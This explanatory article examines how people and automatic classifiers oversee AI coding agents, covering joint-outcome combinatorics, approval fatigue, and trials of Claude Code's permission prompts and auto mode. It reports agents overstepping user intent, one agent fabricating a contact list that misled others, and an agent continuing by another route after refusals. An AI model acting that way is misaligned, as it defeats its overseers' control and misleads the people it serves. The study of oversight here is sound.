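# One person approving the combined plans of many AI agents

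## Why approving many agents differs from approving one

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal in a loop of planning a step, acting with its tools and observing the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a single prompt or a fixed workflow. Agents can delete files, spend money and change software that thousands of people rely on, so the companies that run them often make them stop before certain actions and ask a person, the approver, to say yes or no. Each question, whether about one action or a whole plan, is an approval request.

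Approving a single agent's work is already demanding. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), each decision requires the approver to judge the step as an expert in the task would, anticipate unintended results, follow a plan with many steps, and remember the agent's goal, present state and earlier actions. But a single agent that waits for each answer makes its requests one at a time, so the approver can judge each action against the state that the previous action left behind. With several agents, requests arrive in parallel. Each request describes the systems as they were when that agent last checked them, and usually doesn't mention the other requests.

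Suppose four agents look after an online shop's systems. One asks to upgrade the customer database. Another, whose job is to cut storage costs, asks to delete old backups. A third asks to restart the payment server for a security update, and a fourth asks to email a discount code to every customer. The engineer on duty receives all four requests, and each is routine. But if the database upgrade fails after the backups are deleted, the shop has no copy to restore. If the discount brings in buyers while the payment server is restarting, they can't pay.

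The joint outcome of several approved actions is what happens when they all take effect. An interaction occurs when the effect of one action depends on whether another also happens, as with the database move and the backups. The engineer could decide the four requests one by one or together as a batch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends batch review, among other forms of oversight, because with long chains of agent actions "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action". Seeing the requests together helps with interactions, but the approver still has to spot them. Summaries make a batch quicker to read but can hide important details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a person who approves a high-level plan and so cannot catch a wrong value in one of its commands.

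### Counting the combinations

An approver who answers n yes-or-no requests can approve any of 2^n possible sets of requests, because each request is either approved or rejected. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs of requests, because each of the n requests can pair with n−1 others, and n(n−1) counts every pair twice. If the approver accepts all n and the actions happen one after another, they can happen in n! = n × (n−1) × … × 1 orders.

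| Requests | Sets the approver could approve | Pairs | Triples | Orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 45 | 120 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 190 | 1,140 | about 2.4 × 10^18 |

Going from 10 requests to 20 doubles the reading. It roughly quadruples the pairs, and it squares the number of sets.

Agents may also offer a choice of plans. If each of n agents proposes k plans and the approver picks one from each agent, there are k^n combinations. Ten agents with three plans each give 59,049. If the approver may also reject all of an agent's plans, there are four options per agent and 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations, the same number as for twenty yes-or-no requests.

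If a person needs 30 seconds to read a request and 30 seconds to check whether two requests clash, reading twenty requests takes ten minutes and checking all 190 pairs takes 95 minutes. Checking all 1,140 groups of three, at 30 seconds each, would take nine and a half hours.

Most of the joint outcomes counted here may well be harmless, and nobody would go through a million sets by hand. If each extra action can only add to the danger, the approver can check just the largest set, because if all twenty actions are safe together, so is every smaller selection. This shortcut fails when one action protects against another. Suppose one agent asks to switch the shop to its standby database and another asks to shut down the main database for repairs. Approving both is fine if the switch comes first. Approving only the shutdown takes the shop offline, so an engineer who refuses the switch out of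 caution makes the shutdown dangerous.

A single combination can also be too much to think through. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) reports an experiment in which people interpreted graphs of statistical interactions. They could not easily break the task into smaller parts because every variable affected the answer. Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way ones. Approving work on familiar systems differs from reading graphs in a laboratory, since approvers have notes, tools and experience to help them. Still, approvers are probably bad at holding five interdependent actions in mind at once.

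### Four servers, two of which must stay up

Checking every pair looks like a workable compromise between reading requests singly and examining every set. A small example is enough to break it.

A website runs on four identical servers and needs at least two of them to carry its traffic. Three agents ask at the same moment to restart one server each, one to finish a security update on server A, one to apply a memory setting on server B, and one to clear a full disk on server C. If the approver allows any one or two of these restarts, at least two servers stay up. If all three go ahead together, only one server is left and the site goes down.

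Seven of the eight possible sets are safe here. An approver who checks each of the three requests and each of the three pairs will correctly judge all six to be safe, but approving all three requests together will cause an outage. Checking triples as well would not always be enough. If ten agents each ask to restart a different one of ten servers, and six servers must stay up, then all 45 pairs, 120 triples and 210 sets of four are safe, but every one of the 252 sets of five brings the site down.

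Anyone who knows the rule can skip all of this and count how many servers would be down at once. The hard part is knowing that the limit exists and that these requests count toward it, since a request to clear a disk may not mention either. The same three restarts are harmless one after another if each server is back before the next one stops, so approving them on the condition that they run one at a time is often better than a plain yes or no.

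Software can enforce a rule like this. *Disruptions*, a documentation page for Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs programs across many machines, gives the example of an application with three copies, at least two of which must stay available. An administrator empties one machine for maintenance, which removes one copy, and the system starts a replacement elsewhere. If the administrator tries to empty another machine before the replacement is ready, the command waits. Later, when three copies are available again, the administrator tries to empty a machine that holds two of them. The system removes one and blocks the removal of the other. This is a conflict check, an automatic test of whether two or more requests affect the same thing. An administrator can still bypass the limit by deleting a copy directly, and a hardware failure can still take a copy down, though the system counts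 that loss against the limit.

Three restart requests in the same minute would often be correlated, meaning that one event caused them all. For example, a single security notice can prompt every agent that maintains a server to request a restart. Reid and colleagues describe a related hazard, in which a company starts many copies of an agent from one specification and a flaw in that specification appears in all of them. An approver who treats the requests as independent will greatly underestimate the chance of a clash.

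Finding the mistake afterwards is also hard, because someone who reviews the log will see three sensible requests and three defensible approvals. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, in which the harm comes from many individually reasonable actions and no single step is decisive.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) shows the problem more generally by proving that two agents, each unable to reach a forbidden result alone, can reach it when their abilities combine. The proof uses a diagram in which an arrow can start from several things at once and takes effect only when all of them are present. An ordinary diagram, in which each arrow runs from one thing to one other, cannot represent such a requirement without extra artificial points. In one of Spera's examples, a travel assistant can offer a discounted package only when a flight, a hotel and an insurance policy are all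 in place. Spera also found that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from public collections of multi-step tasks contained a step that needed several others jointly. This figure does not show how many of those joint requirements could do harm.

Evidence from ordinary software suggests that pairs account for many problems, but not all. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, summarises studies from 1999 to 2004 in which one or two conditions triggered most failures, progressively fewer failures needed three or more, and nearly all needed at most six. This pattern makes it practical to test combinations automatically. However, bugs inside a program differ from clashes between separate actions, and it can take any number of actions to exceed a shared limit.

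### When separate approval is enough

An approver can often decide two requests separately without losing anything. This is true when the actions share no resource, count against no common limit and have no required order, as with correcting a typo on the careers page and changing the paper size on a warehouse printer. Requests to restart two servers behind the same website need to be considered together because both actions affect that site.

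Database researchers have worked out a precise form of the condition for a similar problem. When several machines hold copies of the same data, each can work faster if it accepts changes without consulting the others, but some changes then contradict each other. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) consider an invariant, a rule that must hold at all times. Two machines start with the same valid data, make changes that keep their own copies within the rule, and then merge the results. Bailis and colleagues proved that the machines never need to consult each other if the merged data always obeys the rule, and that they do need to if any merge could break it, unless the system gives up something else, such as always answering requests. Applied to approvals, this means that separate decisions are enough when actions that are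 acceptable apart always remain acceptable together.

Whether actions that are valid separately remain valid together depends on both the rule and the action. In one of Bailis and colleagues' examples, one machine gives employee number 5 to Stan while another gives it to Mary. Each record is valid alone, but the merged list has a duplicate. Giving each machine its own range of numbers prevents this. In another example, a number must stay above a minimum. Subtractions made separately can break this rule when combined, but additions never can. A restart subtracts one from the number of running servers, so the four-server case needs coordination.

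Bailis and colleagues also report that two transactions were enough to expose every unsafe combination they came across. This is consistent with the four-server example because their test lets the two changes begin from any valid state the system can reach, including one in which a server is already restarting. From there, two more restarts leave only one server, so the pair is unsafe. The approver in the example checked pairs only against the present state, with all four servers up. It would be better to check whether any two requests would still be safe if some of the others had already gone ahead. Even that may not always be enough, since Bailis and colleagues allow that longer histories could be needed to expose violations of more unusual rules.

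*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a system with a $100,000 budget in which one agent may spend $45,000 and another may spend $60,000. Each purchase fits the budget, but together they exceed it by $5,000. The paper distinguishes local rules, which concern only what one agent reads or changes, from cross-cutting rules, which concern what at least two agents read or change. An agent's own checks can enforce a local rule, but a cross-cutting rule needs a decision-maker that can see the whole system. In Sterling's design, that decision-maker is a program that accepts or rejects every proposed change.

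Plans can also interact through the rules that govern them, as when a new result changes which limit applies. Sterling's example is drug testing under a public health programme in Arizona. A patient who has gone more than 90 days without a positive result may have three detailed tests in 90 days. A positive screening result moves the patient to a stricter tier, which allows one detailed test every seven days. If the patient had a detailed test three days earlier, the programme will not pay for the detailed follow-up test that the clinic now orders, but a billing agent working from yesterday's records would approve it.

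The approver can use this way of sorting rules to divide requests into groups that can be decided separately. The approver first lists what each request reads, changes or uses up, then connects any two requests that share an item on their lists or depend on the same limit or order. Requests linked by any chain of connections belong to one group. If 20 requests fall into five unrelated groups of four, each group has 2^4 = 16 sets, so the approver has 5 × 16 = 80 sets to consider instead of 1,048,576. The groups contain only 30 pairs in total, which take 15 minutes to check at 30 seconds each.

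The saving depends on the groups being unrelated. One overlooked link between two of the five groups merges them into a group of eight, with 256 sets, and raises the total from 80 to 304. If all five rely on the same login service and several requests affect it, the approver again has a single group of twenty. Bailis and colleagues warn that the analysis protects only the rules that somebody has written down, and this limit applies to every method of this kind.

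Links can be hard to see because agents affect one another without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues recount an episode from AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share files and a group chat. In mid-2025 one agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name, a step few approvers would have questioned. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list was real, and four of them spent four days searching for it while people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

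### How approvers fail

The limits on the approver described so far are purely arithmetic. Real approvers also suffer from approval fatigue, scrutinizing each request less as mostly harmless requests pile up. Four more specific failings contribute to bad approvals and call for different remedies.

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people who review code written by AI agents, found that among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, the rate rose for 65%.

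Falling vigilance means that people get worse at noticing occasional signals the longer they work on a task. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the research to experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1948, in which the decline was robust after the first half hour. A half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to pay attention had no effect.

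People also miss things because those things are rare, even when the people looking aren't tired. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which making the target of a visual search rarer was enough to raise the share of missed targets from 10% to between 30% and 40%. The searchers could see just as well as before, and the main change was that they required more evidence before saying a target was there. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, so training does not eliminate it. A harmful combination of plans among hundreds of harmless ones is a similarly rare target, though an approver reads and reasons about plans, while these subjects searched pictures.

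Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Approval requests encourage this bias because they usually include the agent's own argument for going ahead. In the four-server example, all three arguments would have been sound, which makes the bias harder to resist.

Asking a person to approve more actions can make them less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary safeguards, one that sends a person five actions a day and another that sends five hundred. The person who gets five reads them carefully, but the one who gets five hundred is clicking "approve" out of habit by about the three-hundredth harmless request, and lets through a malicious action later in the queue. The paper proposes treating human attention as a limited resource, to be used where it does the most good.

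Checking combinations uses that same budget. At 30 seconds a pair, an approver with 20 requests checks 60 pairs in the first half hour and has 130 left.

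## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out by reading and editing the project's files and running commands on the developer's computer. Anthropic has published detailed figures on how people answer the agent's approval requests, including a trial of how often they refuse a dangerous one. Nearly all of this evidence concerns one person supervising one agent, so it shows how well people do an easier job than judging the combined plans of many agents.

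### A prompt before each command

Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes* describes a Manual mode in which the agent stops before most actions that edit a file, run a command or reach the network. The developer reads the proposed action and allows or refuses it. Developers can also write rules that allow or forbid certain commands in advance, or choose the "bypass permissions" mode, which turns off nearly all the prompts.

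A prompt usually shows a command but not its effect, which the approver has to work out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the file contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of 290 collected user reports of file damage by agents. In 80 of the reports, the user had turned on automatic approval for everything, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

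Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). That figure excludes people who see no prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, which turns prompts off. As of June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program written in Python or a similar language, which in practice allows almost any command. 62% of users had either used bypass mode or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands.

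An approval rate of 97% is consistent with careful review. If 99 requests in every 100 were harmless, a perfect approver would approve 99% of them. But developers' accounts suggest that many of these approvals involve little reading. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% reported reading requests carefully, 34% skimming them and 21% approving by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may come from fatigue or a deadline, so a tool should not infer from it that the user wants the same decision made automatically next time.

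Developers who carefully review the code their agents write don't seem to be much more careful when approving the agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who knew of none.

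### An automatic check takes over

Anthropic's response was auto mode, in which a second language model, the classifier, decides whether actions can go ahead in place of the person. Anthropic announced it as a research preview on 24 March in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) and opened it to all users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. On 22 October Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans. By late November it was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, although users and administrators can still choose Manual mode.

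Auto mode first applies the developer's own rules, except those broad enough to allow any code to run. It then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project without a check. Most other actions go to the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs toward blocking. The second handles only the actions the first one flags, and there the model reasons at length before deciding.

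The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Human approvers have no such protection from persuasive arguments. After a block, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the person starts to receive prompts again.

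In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action by hand.

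### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 people

To compare the classifier with ordinary approvers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

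The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that it had allowed. The remaining numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
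| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from the testers as well as the classifier would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937, and raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the ones it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

The human catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but different people saw the command early and late, and Anthropic does not report whether the vendor randomized when it appeared. Testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt.

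Even if fatigue explains the whole decline, it explains only a small part of the failure to catch dangerous commands. If every tester had kept up the early catch rate, the overall rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%. Breaks and shorter sessions would not have fixed the problem, because testers who had barely started missed five out of six dangerous commands.

### How far to trust the trial

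Anthropic sells Claude Code, commissioned the trial, and published the results in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default. That is a reason to replicate the trial, though small choices in the analysis could not explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

A bigger problem is that the testers weren't working on their own projects. A destructive command couldn't destroy anything they cared about, and some may have approved it for that reason. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of developers were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. A developer whose own database is at stake would probably do better than 13.6%, but nobody has measured how much better.

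The trial also counted only missed dangers, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how often commands were wrongly blocked among the testers' ordinary requests. The false alarm rate of 0.4% in Anthropic's earlier tests suggests that such errors are rare in the company's own work.

People did far better in an experiment where the unwanted actions were common and easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who approved or refused actions one at a time blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones.

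In that experiment, more than a third of the actions were unwanted, compared with one prompt per session in Anthropic's trial. The prompts also used plain language instead of shell commands. Both differences should help people catch unwanted actions, the first because people miss rare targets more often. The experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each difference mattered. Unwanted actions are also not always dangerous, and 88% of this group let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

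### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher for manually approved sessions at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

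These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not give the rate of harm in ordinary use. If the safety system flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have the higher rate of serious harm overall. Anthropic does not report the flagging rate for each mode or the number of sessions it graded.

Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand, so users who follow this advice put their riskiest work in the manual group. Some of the difference may therefore reflect the tasks rather than the quality of the approvals. The comparison is useful mainly because its result agrees with the trial's in a setting where mistakes had real consequences.

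### Outside tests of the classifier

Outside comment on these results has been mixed. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post that shares its title with Anthropic's article, accepts that constant prompting tires people and that auto mode is the better choice. But he points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also asks for more independent confirmation of a test, run by an outside firm but commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions succeeded. He doubts that any automatic check could recognise a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal step in running a project's tests. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

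*Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, used tasks that deliberately left the limits of the request unclear. It found a miss rate far above the 17% Anthropic had reported, partly because file edits inside the project are never sent to the classifier.

In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reused those tasks on Claude Code and two competing tools. The 128 tasks included cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions that fell outside the permitted scope and blocked 19 of the 52 that were within it. It therefore blocked 46% of the actions it should have blocked and 37% of those it should have allowed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted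 the same 24 actions twice more, the classifier approved 10 and then 16 of them.

Most of these errors occurred because the rule the agent broke appeared in neither the user's request nor the information the agent had found. This was true of 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three tools. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old experiment files without mentioning that colleagues' files must stay.

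Yang and colleagues then added to each request one statement naming the environment, owner and component that the agent could touch. On the same recorded actions, the Claude Code classifier's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its false-block rate from 42% to 2%. When all three agents repeated the full tasks with the statement included, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

These statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy developer's instructions often won't be. The sample of dangerous actions was also small, and the tasks were deliberately ambiguous. Still, the result suggests that an approver can do more good by stating limits before the work starts than by answering many more prompts. A human approver who doesn't know whose files an agent is about to delete has the same difficulty as the classifier.

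### Plans and single actions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic.

In plan mode, the agent studies the project without editing its source files and writes a plan. The user can approve the plan and let auto mode carry it out, approve it and review each edit, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. The user normally sees the plan before the edits begin, when changing direction takes little work. Seeing several steps together also gives the user a chance to notice conflicts between them, for example that the second step deletes something the fifth step needs.

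Approving plans instead of individual commands would also mean far fewer requests for someone overseeing many agents. Suppose ten agents each need to run 40 commands. Approving every command means 400 requests, which form 79,800 pairs. Checking them all at 30 seconds a pair would take 665 hours. Ten plans form only 45 pairs, which would take less than 23 minutes.

Users normally ask for a revision by choosing the third option on the plan prompt, "No, keep planning", so a user who wants a smaller change or a different method rejects the plan even if it is safe. The 39% therefore can't show that people catch more danger in plans.

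Developers cite misunderstandings and poor approaches more often than danger as reasons for stepping in. When Wu and colleagues asked why they intervened in an agent's work, 65% named a misunderstood task or a wrong direction, 54% a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% a risky or destructive command. To find out whether people catch more danger in plans than in individual commands, someone would have to plant harmful plans among good ones and count the refusals, as Anthropic's vendor did with commands.

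The high rejection rate shows that people will read a request and push back when they have opinions about its subject. A plan lets them refuse a whole approach, which is hard to do one command at a time. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, then watched the agent carry on by another route and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits behind those refusals.

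However, approving a plan does not settle its details. If the user then lets auto mode carry out the steps, only the classifier checks most commands other than ordinary file edits.

Another possibility is to keep asking about single actions but show each one with the history needed to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may send an auditor summary totals but not the underlying invoices. The agent copies invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the approver knows where the contents came from.

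The researchers divided 80 volunteers into four groups, and each volunteer judged six harmless and six harmful requests. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the harmful requests. This fell to 43% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and to 33% when it also included the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. The last version contained the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones into a statement of what the action would do, and approvals fell to 24%.

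Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further drop from 33% to 24% could be due to chance, since the adjusted estimate ranged from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening. The more informative prompts also took longer. A typical decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the joined statement, so an approver could make about half as many decisions in the same time. For harmful requests that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the joined statement did no better than the log.

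That experiment comes closest to testing how people judge a joint outcome, but all the steps came from one agent. In Anthropic's trial, each command was dangerous by itself and each tester dealt with a single agent. Neither study measured whether people notice when two acceptable requests from different agents conflict.

The classifier's own checks are similarly narrow. According to Anthropic, each one covers a pending action and part of a session's transcript. When an agent delegates work to helper agents, the classifier also reviews the task it gives them, their actions and their final report. But if agents in three separate sessions each tried to restart a different one of the four servers in the earlier example, each check would cover only one reasonable restart. A classifier that caught every individually dangerous command could still approve all three restarts, which together would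 take the website down.

### A formula for an approver who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, the June 2026 paper that compared five requests a day with five hundred, also gives a formula for how an approver tires. Its author, Emre Turan, defines an approver's reliability r as the chance of catching a dangerous action after l reviews:

r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

C is the approver's capacity, the number of requests he or she can review before tiring. With C = 25, the approver catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. Each further review lowers reliability by 0.02, so it falls to 0.5 after 50 reviews and to 0.2 after 65, where it stays.

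Turan combined this imaginary approver with a real automatic guard. The guard gave each of 125 coding actions a risk score from 0 to 100, allowed those below a threshold and escalated the rest to the approver. Lowering the threshold sends more requests to the approver. A dangerous action can get through because the guard scored it too low to escalate or because the approver was tired and allowed it.

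| Capacity C | Safest share to escalate | Danger getting through at that share | Danger getting through if everything is escalated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the safest policy escalates 64% of actions and lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything lets 57% through. For example, the approver catches a dangerous action that is 66th in the queue only 20% of the time, because their reliability has fallen to its minimum by then. If the guard lets 30 harmless requests from earlier in the queue go ahead without review, the dangerous action moves up to 36th, where the approver catches it 78% of the time.

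The guard will sometimes mistakenly let a dangerous action skip review. But an exhausted approver would have had only a 20% chance of stopping it. Escalating fewer actions therefore helps until the dangerous actions the guard lets through outweigh those a fresher approver catches.

Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and said that the result follows from that assumption, so it isn't evidence of how people actually tire. The 125 actions came from one small collection weighted toward hard cases, and Turan labelled 83 as needing approval or a block. In ordinary coding work most requests are harmless, and a guard that escalated 64% of them would be nearly as tiring as Manual mode, so nobody should treat that figure as a recommended setting.

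The most obvious weakness in Turan's model is its assumption that a fresh approver catches everything. In Anthropic's trial, people caught about 17% early in a session, which is less than Turan assumes for an exhausted approver. The relative decline is more plausible. Scaling the curve down so that a fresh approver catches 17% gives 8.5% after 50 reviews and 3.4% after 65, reasonably close to the 5% that Anthropic found after 50 or more prompts.

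This scaling doesn't change the safest escalation rate, because it multiplies every chance of catching a danger by the same number, but it removes most of the benefit of using that rate. With C = 25, about 90% of dangerous actions would get through at the best setting, compared with about 93% if everything went to the person. When approvers are as weak as the testers in Anthropic's trial, choosing how often to ask them matters much less than giving them requests they can judge.

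Yan's experiment supports this. Eighteen requests are within a capacity of 25, so the formula predicts that people would catch every unwanted action, but those who decided all 18 requests blocked only 60%. A second group received only ten requests because a language model had already approved eight harmless ones. They blocked 54%, no more than the first group.

A third group set rules in advance for broad types of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unwanted requests they received, compared with 40% in the group that decided every action and 46% in the group that received only ten requests. Yan added some participants to this third group later without random assignment, so this comparison is less reliable than the others. Still, the results give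 no sign that people become stricter when they receive fewer requests.

Turan's guard can only allow an action or escalate it, whereas auto mode can also refuse one without taking up the approver's attention. Being able to refuse matters a great deal if the classifier catches 89% of clear dangers and the person catches at most 17%. The person is then more useful for questions the classifier can't settle, such as whether the user consented to a deletion or which colleague owns the files.

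Planning around a limited expert predates its use with coding agents, and Turan credits two earlier methods. Both come from research on when a program should decide a case itself and when it should pass the case to a human expert. FALCON (Zhang et al., 2026) uses fatigue curves based on psychology to model how an expert's accuracy changes. DeCCaF (Alves et al., 2024) treats each expert's error rate as fixed, but assigns cases according to how serious mistakes would be and how many cases each expert can handle.

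Turan leaves the case of one approver and many agents to future work. In the formula, each request is dangerous or safe on its own, so a joint outcome such as the three server restarts would not count as a danger.

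## Alert queues in security centres and hospitals

Security analysts and doctors were working through long queues of computer-generated alerts well before coding agents existed. Analysts in a security operations centre decide which alarms about an organisation's computers point to a real attack. Doctors who prescribe by computer see automatic warnings, for example that a new drug clashes with one the patient already takes, and either follow or override them. Overriding a warning resembles approving a request because the action goes ahead, and dismissing an alarm is similar because whatever triggered it continues. Researchers have studied both groups doing their own jobs, whereas the testers in Anthropic's Claude Code trial worked on projects that weren't theirs.

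### Alarms in a security operations centre

Security tools watch a network and raise an alert when activity matches a rule, such as the signature of known malware. A central system combines alerts from several tools into alarms, which analysts investigate. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people at seven security centres, five of them in the UK. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

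The 99% in the title is a lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false, "but we still have to look at them", the analyst said. One survey respondent also reported only one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, but another reported 50 real threats in every 200.

Many of these alarms are "benign triggers", which interviewees distinguished from a tool's mistakes. The rule matches correctly, but the activity is legitimate. One centre's client sells a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale sets off an alarm. The analysts can't turn the rule off because a real attack could look the same.

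Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected 115 million alerts from one security centre over four years, or roughly 79,000 a day. In a presentation of the study, Yang (2024) counted 227 reports of true attacks there between 2002 and 2022. Even if all 227 had fallen within the four years of alert logs, the centre would have received about 500,000 alerts for each one.

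Nobody can read all of a queue like that. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alert, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on the tool's own severity score. An attacker who knows these habits can hide among the classes of alert that nobody reads. Staff may also fail to act on high-severity alerts. Before the 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target, a new detection tool flagged the malware as high risk. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action.

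Analysts most often lack knowledge of what other people are doing. In an interview by Alahmadi and colleagues, an analyst described a flood of unusual network traffic that the team spent time investigating. The traffic came from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling them. The networking team sat at the next desks and didn't know about the tool either.

Experienced analysts seem to judge single alarms fairly well. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a working security centre real alarms from that centre and asked which ones indicated a security problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct reason. The 83% figure does not separate missed attacks from false alarms, and people probably take more care when they know that researchers are watching.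 The lack of correct reasons matters when checking an approver's work, because a log of correct decisions with wrong justifications gives little idea of how that person will handle an unfamiliar case.

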